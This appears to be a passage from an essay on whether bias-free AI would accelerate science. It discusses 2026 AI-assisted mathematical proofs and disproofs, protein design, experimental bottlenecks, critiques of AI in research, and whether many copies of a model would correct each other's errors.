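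The third case is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to achieve this speed with random choices, so they had good reason to look for a method without them. That people could simplify the result suggests that they were able to understand it and may have missed a route they could have taken.

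### Conjectures that experts wrongly believed

Bias is a more plausible explanation where a whole field expected the wrong answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a sheet of paper. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with an arrangement that gains roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

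The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, gave four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find the disproof:

- spend serious time on the problem;
- bet against Erdős and try to disprove the conjecture;
- want to translate his construction into the language of number fields, which are extended systems of numbers;
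- know class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, well enough to do so.

Only the second condition is directly about a wrong expectation, though the third may reflect a neglected route. The other two concern effort and knowledge. Suppose one mathematician in ten meets each condition, independently of the others. Then one in 10,000 meets all four. If nobody had been inclined to trust Erdős, the figure would rise tenfold to one in 1,000, but the machine's knowledge and patience would still matter more. Bloom credits the AI with combining "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery".

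Other mathematicians put more weight on expectations. In Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности*, a Russian news report, Samuel Mansfield of the University of Manchester says the result came about partly because mathematicians had never considered that Erdős might be wrong. He adds that few geometers know enough number theory to have found the disproof even if they had tried. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says the necessary ideas were already in the literature, though combining them took ingenuity.

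The follow-up work suggests that humans could have found the route. Nine mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon used the same technique to improve the result slightly. But Sawin also explained that a more obvious version of the idea, extending the old grid within a single richer number system, leads back to Erdős's limit. A mathematician who tried it could reasonably have given up. The model instead moved to a richer system at every step.

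The Jacobian conjecture is the best candidate for a problem with a simple answer that researchers overlooked. It concerns rules that use polynomials to move points in space. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can always reverse the movement. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in more than two dimensions, and its formula is short enough to fit in a social media post.

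Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for decades, and several published proofs turned out to contain errors. At least one person considered that it might be false, remarking on a mathematics forum in 2017 that a clever undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample. Even a short formula can be one of billions of candidates, so the search may have been hard even for people who doubted the conjecture. But checking a candidate takes little work, which makes it more likely that some of the delay came from too little searching for counterexamples.

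The Exponential Time Hypothesis had even wider influence. It holds, roughly, that no method can solve certain logical puzzles much faster than searching through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. OpenAI's models disproved it in October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that computer scientists widely believed it and had based hundreds of papers on it. Such a belief can persist because people who think a faster method is impossible have little reason to look for one. Zollman's simulated researchers similarly stopped learning about a treatment once they had all given up on it.

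These experts could all have been wrong without being biased. If experts are justifiably 90 per cent sure of each of ten conjectures, one should turn out false on average. Problems that stay open for decades are also likely to include an unusually large share of false conjectures, because a false conjecture stays open while everyone tries to prove it. A fairer test would record experts' probabilities for a large set of open problems before machines attempt them. If far more of the favoured answers proved wrong than those probabilities implied, that would show the experts were overconfident.

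Some of the year's other results point more clearly to the limits of human ability. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly better approximate solutions to many problems are out of practical reach. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026, among 372 results. In November Anthropic announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to the investor newsletter Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, and seems to draw on much of modern number theory. Even a mathematician free of bias could not have written it by hand.

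### Experiments and testing

Mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, but most scientists have to wait for the results of experiments or observations. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that bind to chosen targets, with some help from specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a report by UA.News.

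At that rate, a laboratory has to test nine designs on average to find one that binds, and 26 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a better designer doubled the success rate, 13 would be enough for the same chance. But a laboratory can test 13 or 26 proteins at the same time, so better judgement would save money more than time. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, and better judgement could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year, as the ulcer trials did.

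Scientists who use AI already report that testing is becoming the bottleneck. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the view that faster thinking moves the delay to later stages of research.

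A backlog can also make unbiased judgement more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and has several hundred waiting. Adding more hypotheses would not help it, but if 20 per cent of those it chose to test were right instead of 10 per cent, it would make ten discoveries a year instead of five with the same equipment. A machine would gain most from freedom from bias when choosing what to test, provided that human choices are biased and not just limited by what anyone knows.

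### Whether more output means more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could even slow science. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare adopting AI tools to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also argue that a surge in new papers would concentrate attention even further on work that is already famous.

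They also expect more errors. Earlier machine-learning methods had led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, often because researchers used tools they did not fully understand. They worry, too, that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep bad theories. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well by adding small extra circles to their orbits. The model with the Sun at the centre predicted them about equally well, so accuracy alone could not show that it was right.

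None of these problems depends on the machine being biased. An unbiased system that produced a thousand good papers a day would still overwhelm human readers. But the argument applies less to a capable machine than to careless users of simple tools. People made most of the errors Narayanan and Kapoor count, and both authors accept that AI could help find errors, for example by checking papers and reproducing their results. Their evidence of a slowdown is also indirect. One measure they cite, based on whether later papers stop citing a study's predecessors, does not count AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a disruptive advance.

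The mathematical results of 2026 partly address their worry about errors. Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without reading it, because it came with a Lean certificate. Volunteers ran several independent checking programs on the Riemann proof and confirmed it within a day.

Understanding a result takes longer. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs when OpenAI released its 372 results. Moshkovitz read the proof of a conjecture she had worked on and found it unclear and full of references to earlier work whose relevance it did not explain. How much this slows research depends on who does the next step. Machines may be able to build on proofs that no person has understood, but people who choose a treatment or decide which problems to fund need to know what a result means.

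### Copies, crowds and collective intelligence

A machine may also have to rely on other machines, as a scientist relies on colleagues. In a 2026 essay in *Science*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence is a social product. On this view, the next large advance would come from many AI agents working with one another and with people, not from a single mind that reasons perfectly. If they are right, organising a machine's interactions well matters more than removing its individual biases, as Popper argued about scientists.

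Petter Holme, who studies networks, is unconvinced. He writes in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and gives the diminishing returns of academic science as an example. He speculates that a surplus of collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge and that the two may now cancel out, in which case a society of AI agents modelled on people would also get stuck. His main point is that we can conclude little from analogies with human society, including his own, because AI systems may soon stop resembling people.

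The year's mathematical results are evidence against the idea that AI has reached the same limit as people, since machines solved problems on which human collaborations had made no decisive progress. The results are less informative about whether groups of machines outperform single ones.

Sotala and Bostrom both expect copies of a machine to cooperate unusually well because they share goals. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, averaging the estimates of a hundred people whose personal errors had a correlation of 0.2 reduced the expected squared error from 109 to about 30. Averaging the estimates of a hundred copies whose personal errors had a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it only to about 99. A population of copies therefore needs unbiased members more than a human community does, because its members disagree less and so are less able to correct each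 other.

Separate companies provide some variety, though they may all pursue the same prizes. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which quantities a short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. Aaronson notes that the two proofs establish different limits, which suggests the companies' systems worked separately. A second proof can add confidence or a new method, but the computing time might have achieved more on a neglected problem. Kitcher's chemists faced the same choice, and machines without cognitive bias would face it too if their owners competed for credit.
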